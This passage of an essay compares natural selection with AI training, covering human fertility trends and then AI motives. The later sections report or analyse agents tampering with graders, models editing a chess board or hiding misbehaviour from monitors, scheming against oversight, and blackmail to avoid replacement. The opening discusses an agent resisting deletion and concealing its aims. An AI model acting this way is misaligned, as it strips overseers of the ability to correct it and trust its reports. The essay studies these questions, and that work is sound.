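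The fifth premise has a different problem. Suppose a woman gives a life with two children and time for music a score of 10, and a life with eight children and no music a score of 4. A pill would reverse these preferences. If she takes it, she will have eight children and be glad of it. But she has to decide with her current preferences, and by those the pill leads to a worse life, so she would refuse it. If she had already taken the pill, she would refuse an antidote for the same reason.

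Dearnaley accepts that an agent's goals will normally give it a reason to oppose replacing them. He argues that since this would be true whether the goals were right or wrong, it is no evidence either way, and a sufficiently intelligent agent would ignore it. The agent should instead look for evidence about which goals are closer to what its makers would want. He points out that people sometimes reflect on their values and change them, even though their old values opposed the change.

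He is right that the woman's refusal is not evidence of which preferences would give her more descendants. But she wanted to know which choice would lead to the life she prefers, and she can answer that correctly from her present preferences. An agent would set its goals aside as uninformative only if it already wanted them to match some outside standard. People who change their values usually have a motive of this kind. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes is acting on his desire for health, and a convert may want to do what God wants.

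A commenter on *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* suggested that a partly selfish agent would be more likely to protect its selfishness than to remove it. If the agent expected people to delete it once they learned what it wanted, it would have a reason to hide its desires and pretend to have more acceptable ones.

Dearnaley replies that a slightly selfish agent would not want to become more selfish. To want that, it would need to believe that it ought to resemble an evolved creature, and natural selection is not acting on it. This is a good argument that selfishness would not grow, but an agent can keep the selfishness it already has. Dearnaley agrees that a sufficiently selfish agent would reject his argument. He places the edge of the basin at the point where self-interest and concern for the makers balance, and thinks that an agent with only a little self-interest would decide to give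 it up.

The position of that edge depends on how much the agent thinks it stands to lose. Let *w* be the weight it gives to its own interests and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to its makers' wishes. Suppose that the makers want to correct it, that the correction is worth *G* to them, and that it costs the agent *L*. The agent accepts when:

(1 − *w*)*G* > *wL*

This is the same as *w* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the correction is a minor change, with *G* = 2 and *L* = 2, any agent that gives its own interests less than half the weight will accept it. If the agent thinks the correction amounts to deletion, and *L* rises to 18, it will accept only if its own interests have less than a tenth of the weight. An agent with *w* = 0.2 would therefore accept the minor change but resist deletion, and it would have a reason to hide what it wanted if that could prevent deletion. The size of the basin depends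 on what the agent expects to lose as well as on how selfish it is, so people could enlarge the basin by giving the agent less to fear from correction.

The calculation also shows why the woman refuses the pill while an agent whose goals include other people's wishes may accept a correction. Her preferences concern children and music, and the pill would lead to less of what she values. The agent's goals refer to what its makers want, and they want the correction. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, part of its goal points to its model of its makers. Such an agent can improve a great deal by learning more about them, as Dearnaley hopes, but this works because it already wanted to do what they wanted before hearing any argument about its purpose.

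An evolved organism could have a pointer too. Someone may want to fulfil her purpose, whatever it is, because she believes a creator gave her one or thinks a life without a purpose is empty. If she becomes convinced that her purpose is to have descendants, she may begin to want them for their own sake. This is probably the easiest way for an inferred purpose to become a goal, and it works just as well when the inference is wrong. An *Antechinus* that wanted above all to fulfil its purpose, and decided that its purpose was to stay alive, would refuse to mate. One that reached the same conclusion but did not care about its purpose would still mate, and so would leave more young.

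## What people do now that they know

As far as anyone knows, humans are the only organisms that have worked out what selection favoured in their ancestors, and they have had time to act on the answer. Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane were among the scientists closest to this work and understood the genetics equally well, but Fisher, a eugenicist who thought that able people ought to have large families, had eight children who survived infancy, while Haldane had no children.

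Nate Soares and Jacob Cannell, who both write about AI, have tried to judge the human species as a whole. Soares thinks people plainly do not aim at fitness, while Cannell thinks humans are one of evolution's greatest successes. They are interested in this because training an AI system may resemble natural selection, but they argue mostly about human behaviour.

### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

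Soares asks readers to imagine a stranger who offers to remove their enjoyment of scenery and paintings. The stranger would replace it with something that serves the useful purposes it once served, such as leading people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but that plans further ahead than instinct can. If readers worry that potential partners would find them dull, the stranger will make them just attractive enough to compensate. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he asks readers who would also refuse whether they decided by counting the descendants they would lose.

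In a harsher version, the person dies at once and her atoms become a machine that only promotes her genes, as effectively as those atoms can. To a fitness maximizer this would be close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it abhorrent. Fear of death does not fully explain the refusal, at least for Soares, who says he would gladly accept if the machine pursued what he would value on full reflection. But he expects that such a machine would soon bring him back to life, so the two offers differ in more than the machine's goal.

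A man who donates sperm can have dozens of children without paying for their food or education. If men wanted fitness above all, they would pay to donate, but sperm banks pay them. The payment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the banks turn most applicants away and expect the rest to donate regularly for months. Even so, few men ever apply.

Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would have greatly raised our ancestors' fitness, because natural selection would probably have made it already. He also grants that people care about having children and love the ones they have, though not above everything else.

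### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell replies that Soares is criticizing a detail of the design and ignoring the outcome. There are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell puts human success at over 10,000 times what would be expected of a typical great ape species. He thinks an ape that reasoned about fitness at every meal would probably have done badly, so not reasoning this way isn't a sign of failure.

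For Cannell, a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to go on reproducing. If this were common, archaeologists might have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or relatives of the elephant that had lost interest in having young, but they have found none. Cannell acknowledges that humanity's own survival is weak evidence, because humans could not have found themselves in a species that had already died out this way. In the discussion below his essay, he also concedes that the ruins are probably missing partly because intelligence hardly ever evolves. If so, their absence is very little evidence of what intelligent species usually do.

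Cannell also doubts that people are as indifferent to fitness as Soares suggests. Noble families cared about bloodlines, and the command to be fruitful and multiply is thousands of years old. In Cannell's view, a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had a word for it. When he wrote the essay, Cannell was about to have a child himself, for reasons he said he could not yet fully articulate.

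### Success by which measure, and compared with what?

Cannell measures evolutionary success by the number of people, or of copies of human genes. His critics answer that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can happen while the total falls. TekhneMakre, a commenter on Cannell's essay, describes a gene that helps its carriers slightly but lowers everybody's output as it spreads. It takes over even if the population shrinks. A gene that slightly harms its carriers but raises everybody's output disappears, however large the shared benefit.

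Cannell objects that on this measure a gene would get a perfect score if it reduced a population from a million to ten and all ten survivors carried it. Selection within a species can have this result, though it is strange to call it success. He adds that selection also acts among groups and species. TekhneMakre accepts this but thinks most selection happens within species.

The critics are right that the size of the human population can't show that people behave as selection favours. If everybody suddenly had twice as many surviving children, the population would double without any gene variant becoming more common relative to the others. The population's size does show that intelligence has not yet made people stop reproducing, which is the failure Cannell had in mind.

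The world had about one billion people in 1800 and over three billion when Hamilton published his rule in 1964, and it has more than eight billion now. The population grew mainly because fewer children die. Around 1800 roughly four in ten died before age five, and today fewer than one in 25 do. Parents were already trying to keep their children alive, and vaccines, clean water and better food helped them succeed. Cannell points out that contraception is also very old, but early methods were unreliable. In the past few generations, large numbers of people have for the first time been able to have sex and decide separately whether to have a child.

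Soares and Cannell also compare people with different alternatives. Cannell compares them with an ordinary ape or an extinct species, and Soares with a person who would give up everything else for fitness. Another commenter on Cannell's essay observed that people could be much worse at reproducing, if nobody cared about their own children, or much better, if men spent their life savings on the chance to donate sperm. Both observations are true, so Soares and Cannell disagree less about what people do than about what to compare it with.

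### Birth rates in 2025 and 2026

Demographers usually compare birth rates by the total fertility rate. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2026) defines it as the average number of live births women would have if they lived through their reproductive years and had children at the birth rates of a given period. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the world's rate fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25.

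The global fertility rate may now be too low to keep the population from eventually shrinking. A rate of 2.1 births per woman is enough in countries where nearly all girls survive to adulthood, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the world as a whole needs about 2.20. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the UN expected a rate of 2.23 in 2026, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick used newer birth registrations and arrived at 2.19 or less. They accept that the gap is within measurement error and think the downward trend matters more than the exact year the rate fell below replacement. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) adds that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall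 of 9.3%.

The table gives some national rates for 2025. The figure for Russia comes from Vedomosti's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), the one for Singapore from Aris, and the others from Qazinform. The last column is each rate divided by 2.1, which is roughly how large the next generation would be relative to the current one if the rate lasted and nobody migrated.

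| Country | Births per woman, 2025 | Next generation as a share of this one |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.87 | 41% |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 41% |
| Colombia | 1.01 | 48% |
| Iran | 1.35 | 64% |
| Russia | 1.37 | 65% |
| Mexico | 1.51 | 72% |

These rates can exaggerate the decline when people are having children later. If every woman has two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year, the total fertility rate falls to about 1.8 while the average keeps rising. Postponement at that pace could not by itself lower the rate to 0.87 or 1.01.

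People also don't seem to be having few children only because they can't feed more. Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia and has set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that housing costs, childcare, women's education and several other standard explanations each failed to explain the worldwide pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. A person who wanted descendants above all would use Singapore's wealth to have more of them.

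Cannell's measure will respond slowly to all this, so humanity could look successful by head count for centuries after most people have stopped replacing themselves. Large generations born decades ago are still having children, which will keep the population growing for some time. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reports that the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about nine billion around 2056. Even if the whole world then settled at 1.5 births per woman, making each generation about 71% as large as the last, humans would take some 30 generations, or around 900 years, to become as rare as chimpanzees.

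### Whether small families leave more descendants

A low birth rate could still be good for fitness. A bird can raise more surviving chicks from five eggs than from eight, and parents might similarly have more grandchildren if they have two well-educated children instead of five poor ones. If each of the two had three children and each of the five had only one, the smaller family would produce six grandchildren and the larger family five.

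In 1995 Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren. Children from larger families were less educated and earned less, but the men with the most children still had the most grandchildren. A man who stopped at two therefore had fewer grandchildren than he could have had.

In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson traced over four generations the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. People who had few children did not end up with more descendants, but their descendants did better socially and economically, especially when the parents were well off. The number of children a person had was a good predictor of their number of descendants.

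Neither study was an experiment, and both covered rich, mostly peaceful societies. Wealth might save a family line in a famine or war that comes once in several centuries, and the earlier example of good and bad years showed that rare disasters can decide which type lasts. But the protection would have to be very strong. If small, wealthy families shrink by 10% a generation, large ones grow by 20%, and disaster strikes one generation in ten, the small families would need more than 13 times the large families' survival rate in that disaster to catch up.

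Goodman and colleagues think people limit their families in response to the cost of raising children who can compete for education and jobs. They are probably not having fewer children as a smarter way to increase their reproductive fitness. In the past, people with higher social standing often had more surviving children, and many parents still want that standing for their children even when it no longer goes with having more surviving children.

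### People who set out to have many children

A few people do use modern methods to reproduce on a large scale. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch sperm donor with at least 550 children, to stop donating to new parents. Dutch guidelines allow 25 children per donor, and the court found that he had misled parents about how many he had. If Meijer has one copy of a rare gene variant, about 275 of his children will have inherited it, compared with an average of one for a father of two.

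Meijer's lawyer said Meijer wanted to help people who could not otherwise conceive. Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, gave a similar reason in 2024, when he announced that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. He said that he first visited a clinic as a favour to a friend, and that its head told him good donors were scarce and it was his civic duty to donate more.

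The Japanese businessman Mitsutoki Shigeta, who had more than a dozen children by surrogate mothers in Thailand, seems to have wanted the children themselves. The founder of a clinic he had used told reporters in 2014 that Shigeta wanted ten to fifteen babies a year until he died, and that he said leaving many children was the best thing he could do for the world. His lawyer said he wanted a large family.

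People may describe their motives incompletely or flatteringly, especially in court, but none of these explanations mentions genes or natural selection. Ordinary motives such as generosity, pride and a sense of duty normally have a modest effect on how many children someone has. Through a sperm bank, a man acting on them can father hundreds, just as people using contraception can act on sexual desire and have none. Very high or very low fitness is therefore weak evidence of whether someone wants fitness.

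Religious groups have more children between them than any donor. Followers of the Quiverfull movement, which spread among American Protestants from the 1980s, reject contraception and leave family size to God. The Amish also have large families, and their numbers have doubled roughly every 20 years. Many of these parents believe that children are part of what God made them for. A belief about one's purpose can therefore change how many children one has, although this belief did not come from evolutionary biology, which many of them reject.

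### How fast selection could strengthen the desire for children

Cannell also argues that selection would reverse the effect of contraception on reproduction. Some people, he says, consciously aim at something like fitness, and if everyone else began to have too few children, the genes behind that motive would become more common.

Breeders estimate the speed of such changes with a short formula:

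*R* = *h*²*S*

*R* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation. *h*², the heritability, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of genes. Suppose the desire for children has a heritability of 0.2, and the parents' average is 0.1 standard deviations above that of their generation. The average desire then grows by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, and takes 50 generations, or about 1,250 years, to grow by one standard deviation. The average person would then want children more than about five-sixths of people do now.

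The assumed *S* of 0.1 implies only a weak connection between wanting children and having them. If people have 1.8 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, then *S* is the correlation between desire for children and number of children, multiplied by 1.3/1.8, so a correlation of 0.14 gives an *S* of 0.1. Reliable contraception should strengthen the connection, because fewer people have children they did not want. With a correlation of 0.4, *S* is 0.29 and the same change takes about 17 generations.

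The number of children can change faster. In the same population, the average adult has 1.8 children, but the average child comes from a family of 2.7 because large families supply more of the next generation. If the number of children has a heritability of 0.2, the average adult has about 0.19 more children with each generation.

A heritability of 0.2 is plausible but uncertain. In a 2015 study of women in Britain and the Netherlands, Felix Tropf and colleagues found that common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in number of children and 15% of the variation in age at first birth. Twin studies usually give higher figures. In 1999, Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen studied Danish twins and found that genetic influences on number of children differed between men and women and between generations. A heritability measured today may therefore not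 hold over the many generations that selection would take.

### Projections with heritable family size

In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page added heritable fertility to a projection of the world's population. The UN had assumed that birth rates in countries with small families would settle around a long-term level. In Collins and Page's model, these rates rise because children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and partly resemble their parents in how many children they have. They concluded that the world's population was unlikely to stabilize in the foreseeable future.

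Since then, birth rates have fallen faster than the UN expected. This doesn't refute the genetic part of the model, since selection could be raising birth rates slowly while other changes lower them much faster. The worldwide fertility rate fell by 1.06 in the 34 years from 1990 to 2024, more than five times the rise of 0.19 per generation that selection would produce in the example above.

Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist had allowed for such changes in 2014. In their cultural model, children learn ways of life from their parents and from other people. If parents influence which way of life their children choose, children from large families tend to have large families themselves, and fertility eventually rises. But it can stay low if new ways of life in which people have few children keep appearing. The model doesn't need genetic differences, so a resemblance between parents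 and children does not show that selection is changing human nature.

Samuel Arenberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that inheritance is not enough to make a population grow. Suppose 5% of people belong to a group that has three children per woman, everybody else has 1.5, and two would be enough to replace each generation. Some of the group's children leave it and have small families. The result depends on how many stay:

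| Generations from now | Total population if 90% stay | Total population if 60% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 33 |
| 9 | 100 | 15 |

If 90% of the children in a high-fertility group stay in it, the group grows by 35% a generation and eventually more than makes up for the decline among everyone else. If 60% stay, the group shrinks by 10% a generation despite its large families. The group's size holds steady if two thirds stay. Arenberg and colleagues add that birth rates are also falling in many high-fertility groups and may drop below replacement.

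Selection could raise birth rates without making people want children more. It favours any heritable difference that leads to larger families under present conditions, which might include carelessness with contraception. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues described what is probably a case of recent selection on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec. Between 1799 and 1940, the age at which women there had their first child fell from about 26 to 22, and the researchers attributed a substantial part of the change to genes. Earlier births led to larger families on the island, whatever the women wanted. Selection for wanting children would be strongest where people can choose exactly how many to have.

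### Selection on people who understand selection

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks what would happen if human technology stayed at its present level and selection continued for vastly longer. Most people might eventually value inclusive fitness for its own sake. Or they might want something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without thinking about fitness. They might also have other long-term goals and pursue fitness to gain power for them. Carlsmith offers this as a loose analogy for AI training and has no firm view on the answer.

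Evolving a desire for as many children as possible would be much easier than attaching a desire to the idea of inclusive fitness, for the reasons Pope gave. A gene that makes babies more appealing only has to strengthen a response people already have. People also want other things that go along with fitness, such as a flourishing family line, although Carlsmith notes that pleasure and status now correlate with fitness so poorly that most people could easily have more descendants than they do.

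People who wanted fitness itself would have an advantage over people who wanted children whenever the two desires led to different choices. If technology stayed at its present level, this would happen often. For example, a woman who wants genetic descendants has a strong reason to donate eggs to strangers, but one who wants to raise a large family has little reason to. Laws that limit the number of children per donor would reduce this advantage, but someone who cared enough about descendants would look for ways around them, as Meijer did, whatever his reason.

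Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that people would pursue fitness as a means to other ends, because so many goals could lead to it. A person who wants a faith, nation or language to flourish long after her death may conclude that it needs many children to carry it on. He thinks it plausible that groups with such long-term aims would come to dominate, and observes that many of the groups closest to maximizing reproduction today have somewhat similar aims. He compares the question to guessing which restaurant is nearest to somebody's house. If the area has a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, the nearest is probably Chinese, even though any particular Mexican restaurant could easily be closer than any particular Chinese one. Similarly, some long-term goal that favours having children may be only a small step from what people value now.

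But a group that has children for the sake of a cause depends on those children adopting it. As Arenberg and colleagues argue, a group with three children per woman shrinks if more than a third of the children leave. The group might also find an easier way to spread its ideas, such as converting other people's children, which would give its members less reason to have their own. People who have children simply because they love children would not stop for that reason.

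Carlsmith imagines two people of equal ability who must stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the money he will receive at the end so that he can make paperclips. Carlsmith expects the first to be the better bricklayer, though he calls the argument speculative, and many people work very well for money. Raising children is similar in some ways. It takes years of small decisions, often in the middle of the night, and a parent who loves the child can make them without having to keep remembering a distant goal.

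The most likely result is therefore probably people who want children much more than most people do now, but still think of inclusive fitness as a term from biology. At the slower rate worked out above, strengthening that desire by one standard deviation would take about 1,250 years, and contraception, work and family life would have to stay much as they are throughout.

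## AI systems that infer what their training selects for

Training shapes an AI system much as natural selection shapes an organism. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever computations led to a high score. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another AI system. Nobody has to write a goal into the system being trained, and it can score well without aiming to.

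A capable language model can also reason about what the grader scores. It learns about graders and rewards from ordinary text before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness. Training could therefore strengthen a desire for reward directly.

### Three kinds of motive behind the same behaviour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to predict an AI system's motives. Their behavioral selection model treats the system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. Patterns that lead to high-scoring actions gain influence over later behaviour. To predict which patterns will control the finished system, one works out which would cause actions that lead to their own selection.

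Suppose a company is training a coding agent, a system that writes and runs programs. Mallen and Shlegeris represent the process as a causal graph, which in simplified form looks like this:

the agent writes code → the tests pass → the agent gets a high reward → training strengthens the pattern behind the code → the pattern has influence after release → the agent gains lasting power

The agent could want something at any point along this chain, which gives three families of motive:

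| Family | What the agent wants | A human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence after release, or a close cause of it such as reward | Someone who wants descendants |
| Schemer | Something that influence after release makes possible, such as lasting power | Someone who has children to carry on a cause |
| Kludge | Several narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the user | Someone who wants food, sex and company |

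A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can behave identically in training. Suppose a fault in the tests lets an agent pass by writing the expected answers into its program. A fitness-seeker does this for the reward. A schemer does it because otherwise training would strengthen other patterns at its expense, and a kludge does it because one of its drives is to pass tests. After release, the agent might gain access to the computer that records its scores. A fitness-seeker that wants reward has a reason to change them. A schemer has a reason to leave them alone and look for a way to weaken human oversight. A kludge may do neither, because nothing like this came up when training shaped its drives.

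The behaviour in training is the same for each motive, so something else must determine which one develops. One factor is how many tasks a motive applies to. If 200 of 10,000 training tasks have faulty tests, a drive to exploit faulty tests can affect only those 200, while a desire for reward can affect all 10,000 and so gives training fifty times as many opportunities to strengthen it. A schemer's goal applies just as widely, but the schemer also has to keep working out that a high score serves its long-term aim. If this reasoning never changes what the agent does in training, nothing preserves it, and it may fade until only the desire for a high score remains.

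Natural selection gave animals something more like a kludge, partly because an animal cannot observe its own fitness. This reason applies less to a coding agent, which can often run the tests itself and predict its reward within minutes. But the argument assumes that training brings the agent close to the best-scoring behaviour, and Mallen grants that it is hard to know how close a real system gets.

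### Goals that are close to reward

In January 2026 Mallen argued, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, that anyone who finds it plausible that an AI would seek reward should find several nearby goals about equally plausible. The usual picture is of an agent that wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. But many training methods strengthen each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

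*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.7, and an agent can choose between a reward of 6 at once and a reward of 10 two steps later. The second option gives more reward in total, but its return is 4.9, so an agent that wanted the highest return for each action would take the 6. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, so every action has the same return as the whole episode, and training cannot distinguish the two goals.

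An agent might instead want influence, and be willing to give up reward for it. Some training methods limit how much one result can change the system. Suppose training counts any return above 2 as 2, and the agent can choose between a certain return of 2 and a 30% chance of 10. The gamble has the higher expected return, 3 against 2, but it strengthens the pattern that led to it by only 0.6 on average, while the certain return strengthens its pattern by 2. Training therefore favours the cautious pattern. An agent with that pattern may want influence, although, as Mallen points out, it may simply care little about very large returns. Reward relates to influence here much as the number of young that survive one season relates to lifetime fitness.

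If somebody offered an agent a large reward for an act that would lead the company to replace it, the agent would accept if it wanted reward and refuse if it wanted influence. An agent that wants influence resembles a schemer, but it typically wants influence only until the current round of selection and deployment ends, whereas a schemer may plan for decades.

Redwood Research lists further possibilities. Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen those that score above the average. An attempt that scores 0.6 is 0.1 above an average of 0.5 but 0.4 above an average of 0.2, so an agent could gain by making the other attempts fail. Natural selection also depends on how well an organism does relative to others. Another agent might think of itself as a helpful assistant but have learned in training to believe that users want whatever gets a high score. This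 agent is the closest to an organism that has misjudged its purpose. It wants to do what its users want but is mistaken about what that is, so evidence of what they want might change its behaviour, whereas an agent that simply wanted reward would have no reason to change.

### What reflection might do to these goals

Mallen has since said that the behavioral selection model leaves out the important possibility that an AI will think about its own motives and change them as a result. He believes this could be the main influence on what the AI wants. He also expects AI systems, once they are stable enough, to acquire motives from one another, as people acquire many of theirs from their culture.

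He gives two reasons why a desire for reward might not survive reflection. The first is that long-term desires may gradually prevail over short-term ones. Suppose an agent mainly wants reward for its current task, but also slightly wants something decades away. The stronger desire gives it no reason to care what it will want tomorrow, when the task will be over. The weaker desire does, because the distant outcome depends on what the agent goes on wanting. Mallen adds that changing one's motives has short-term effects too, so short-term desires may also give the agent a reason to care about its future motives.

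The second reason is that the idea of reward applies poorly outside ordinary training. An agent that gained complete control of its own reward would have to decide whether it had wanted a large number in a computer's memory, the grader's approval or success at the task. It could not tell from its history, because these always went together in training. Humans likewise could not tell from their own history whether children without DNA would count as descendants.

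Dearnaley expects reflection to bring an AI's goals closer to its makers' wishes, whereas Mallen worries that it will shift the AI from seeking reward to seeking long-term power. Both accounts depend on what else the AI wants when it starts to reflect, and neither has been tested directly.

### Evidence that models reason about their graders

In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 AI agents took part in a test of their cybersecurity skills at OpenAI. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), METR found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering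 with the system that graded them rather than at solving the tasks.

These agents evidently had some idea of what the grader scored and used it to decide what to do. One would expect this of fitness-seekers, but also of schemers and of kludges with a strong drive to pass tests. METR also found that some agents refused or held back, and that some helped others without any benefit to themselves. Agents that wanted only their own reward would have had little reason to do either, so a mixture of motives seems more likely than a single one. Brennan and colleagues caution that the findings do not establish how the agents came to behave this way.

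Several studies from 2025 found related behaviour in more controlled settings. Bondarenko and colleagues had reasoning models play against a strong chess program, and some models edited the board when they could not win by normal play. Baker and colleagues penalized models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. When the training pressure was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. The penalty had selected for reasoning that looked good, which accompanied good behaviour only until that pressure became strong.

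MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models to exploit coding tests and found that the models also behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. A drive limited to coding tests would not explain this, so training must have changed something more general, though not necessarily by creating a desire for reward. Anthropic, an AI company, found that models in simulated workplaces sometimes resorted to blackmail when their assigned goals or continued operation came under threat. This could reflect a wish to stay in use, but a model may also protect itself because it cannot finish its assignment otherwise.

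### Whether evolution is a good comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat human evolution as a warning about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People now satisfy their inherited taste for sugar with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's desires to be related to its training in similarly complicated ways. They expect the differences between what the AI wants and what its training selected for to become dangerous once it can create options that did not exist in training, as people did when they invented contraception.

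Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that AI companies do not train systems the way evolution produced people. Selection shapes brains through genes and takes one step per generation. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, and selection does not intervene when a child starts to learn the wrong thing. To recreate these conditions, an AI developer would have to set up a learning process with its own rewards, give it about a billion times more learning than the outer process that shapes it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability.

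Pope also compares a modern person and her distant ancestor, whose brains learned from different experiences, to two systems that were trained separately. An AI company normally releases the same system it trained. If he is right, contraception does not show how a system that has finished training will behave in new conditions. The distinction matters less for AI systems that keep learning after release.

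Pope expects that training a system to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. But it is hard to say which situations are similar. An agent trained in a way that rewards exploiting faulty coding tests might learn only to exploit such tests, or it might learn to get high scores by any available means. Both are consistent with its training. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result suggests that what a system learns this way can affect its behavior in more situations than one might expect. Pope argues that predictions about AI should rest mainly on evidence from AI systems, so he could accept this result as evidence.

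Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made a similar objection in 2021. Evolution searched for a learning algorithm, whereas engineers write the algorithm and then run it. A genome therefore corresponds to the engineers' code, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to training. On this comparison, the human counterpart of an AI's reward is the reward signal in the brain, not fitness. Someone may know that heroin would produce more of that signal than anything else in her life and still not want it, but people who have tried the drug may want little else. So even on Byrnes's comparison, knowing what training reinforces is not the same as wanting it, though experiencing an unusually strong reward can create the desire. Byrnes's argument is also no reason to think that AI will be safe, because the learning algorithm may still produce desires that its designers did not intend.

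Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, used the comparison differently in 2023, arguing that AI systems will evolve to be selfish and to seek dominance because they meet the three standard conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differential reproduction. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet these minimal conditions and still be much less Darwinian than the evolution of wild animals. Engineers often foresee the effects of a change and can redesign a system from scratch. Companies also copy ideas from each other, so lines of descent become tangled.

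The most important difference is that people choose which systems to keep. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions, but it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. It has also produced fighting dogs, and an army could similarly select for lethal AI systems. The traits that evolve under domestication therefore depend on what the breeders want, so domestication does not necessarily make a system safe.

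An intelligent AI might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would pretend for selfish reasons only if it was already selfish, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to prove. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to the claim that selection among AI systems must produce selfishness, but it doesn't rule out fitness-seekers. Training can strengthen a desire for reward in an agent that isn't already selfish if that desire leads to high scores, which can happen within a single system's training.

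Domestication also works differently when the animal can understand what the breeder is selecting for. A spaniel cannot learn the rules of a dog show and behave gently only in front of the judges, but a language model may be able to learn what its training rewards and behave that way only when it is being evaluated. Selecting for good behavior during evaluation may then not produce the model its developers wanted.

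Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which escaped human control and copied themselves could become dangerous through competition. Van Hateren feared the same of self-copying robots. But even those systems might not evolve blindly, because intelligent ones could plan their own successors.

The comparison with evolution therefore supports only the claim that a process that selects for certain results can produce a system that wants something else. We cannot determine from human evolution how often AI training does this or what such systems want instead.

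### Formal models of selection among AI systems

Two papers from 2026 study selection among AI systems mathematically. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors. Each program produces particular successors with fixed probabilities. Humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and this amount is the program's fitness. Because a successor may have little in common with its parent, Harris arranges the possible programs in an endlessly branching tree, in which evolution never returns to an earlier program.

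Fitness need not rise in this model, since every program could design a worse one. A program's long-term success depends on how well its descendants do over many generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line leads by 3 to 2 after two generations, but trails by 3 to 4 after three and by 3 to 512 after ten. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent.

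He proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and keeps copying itself unchanged, so locked copies preserve each improvement even if later designs are worse.

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from being useful and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently and the earlier conditions hold, selection drives both to their maximum. For example, if usefulness can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, useful and deceptive programs multiply by 12 each generation, while useful and honest ones multiply by 10. If the two groups start out equal in number, the deceptive programs outnumber the honest ones by about 95 to 1 after 25 generations.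 If an automatic score replaced human judgement, selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular, but it could still favour exploiting the score.

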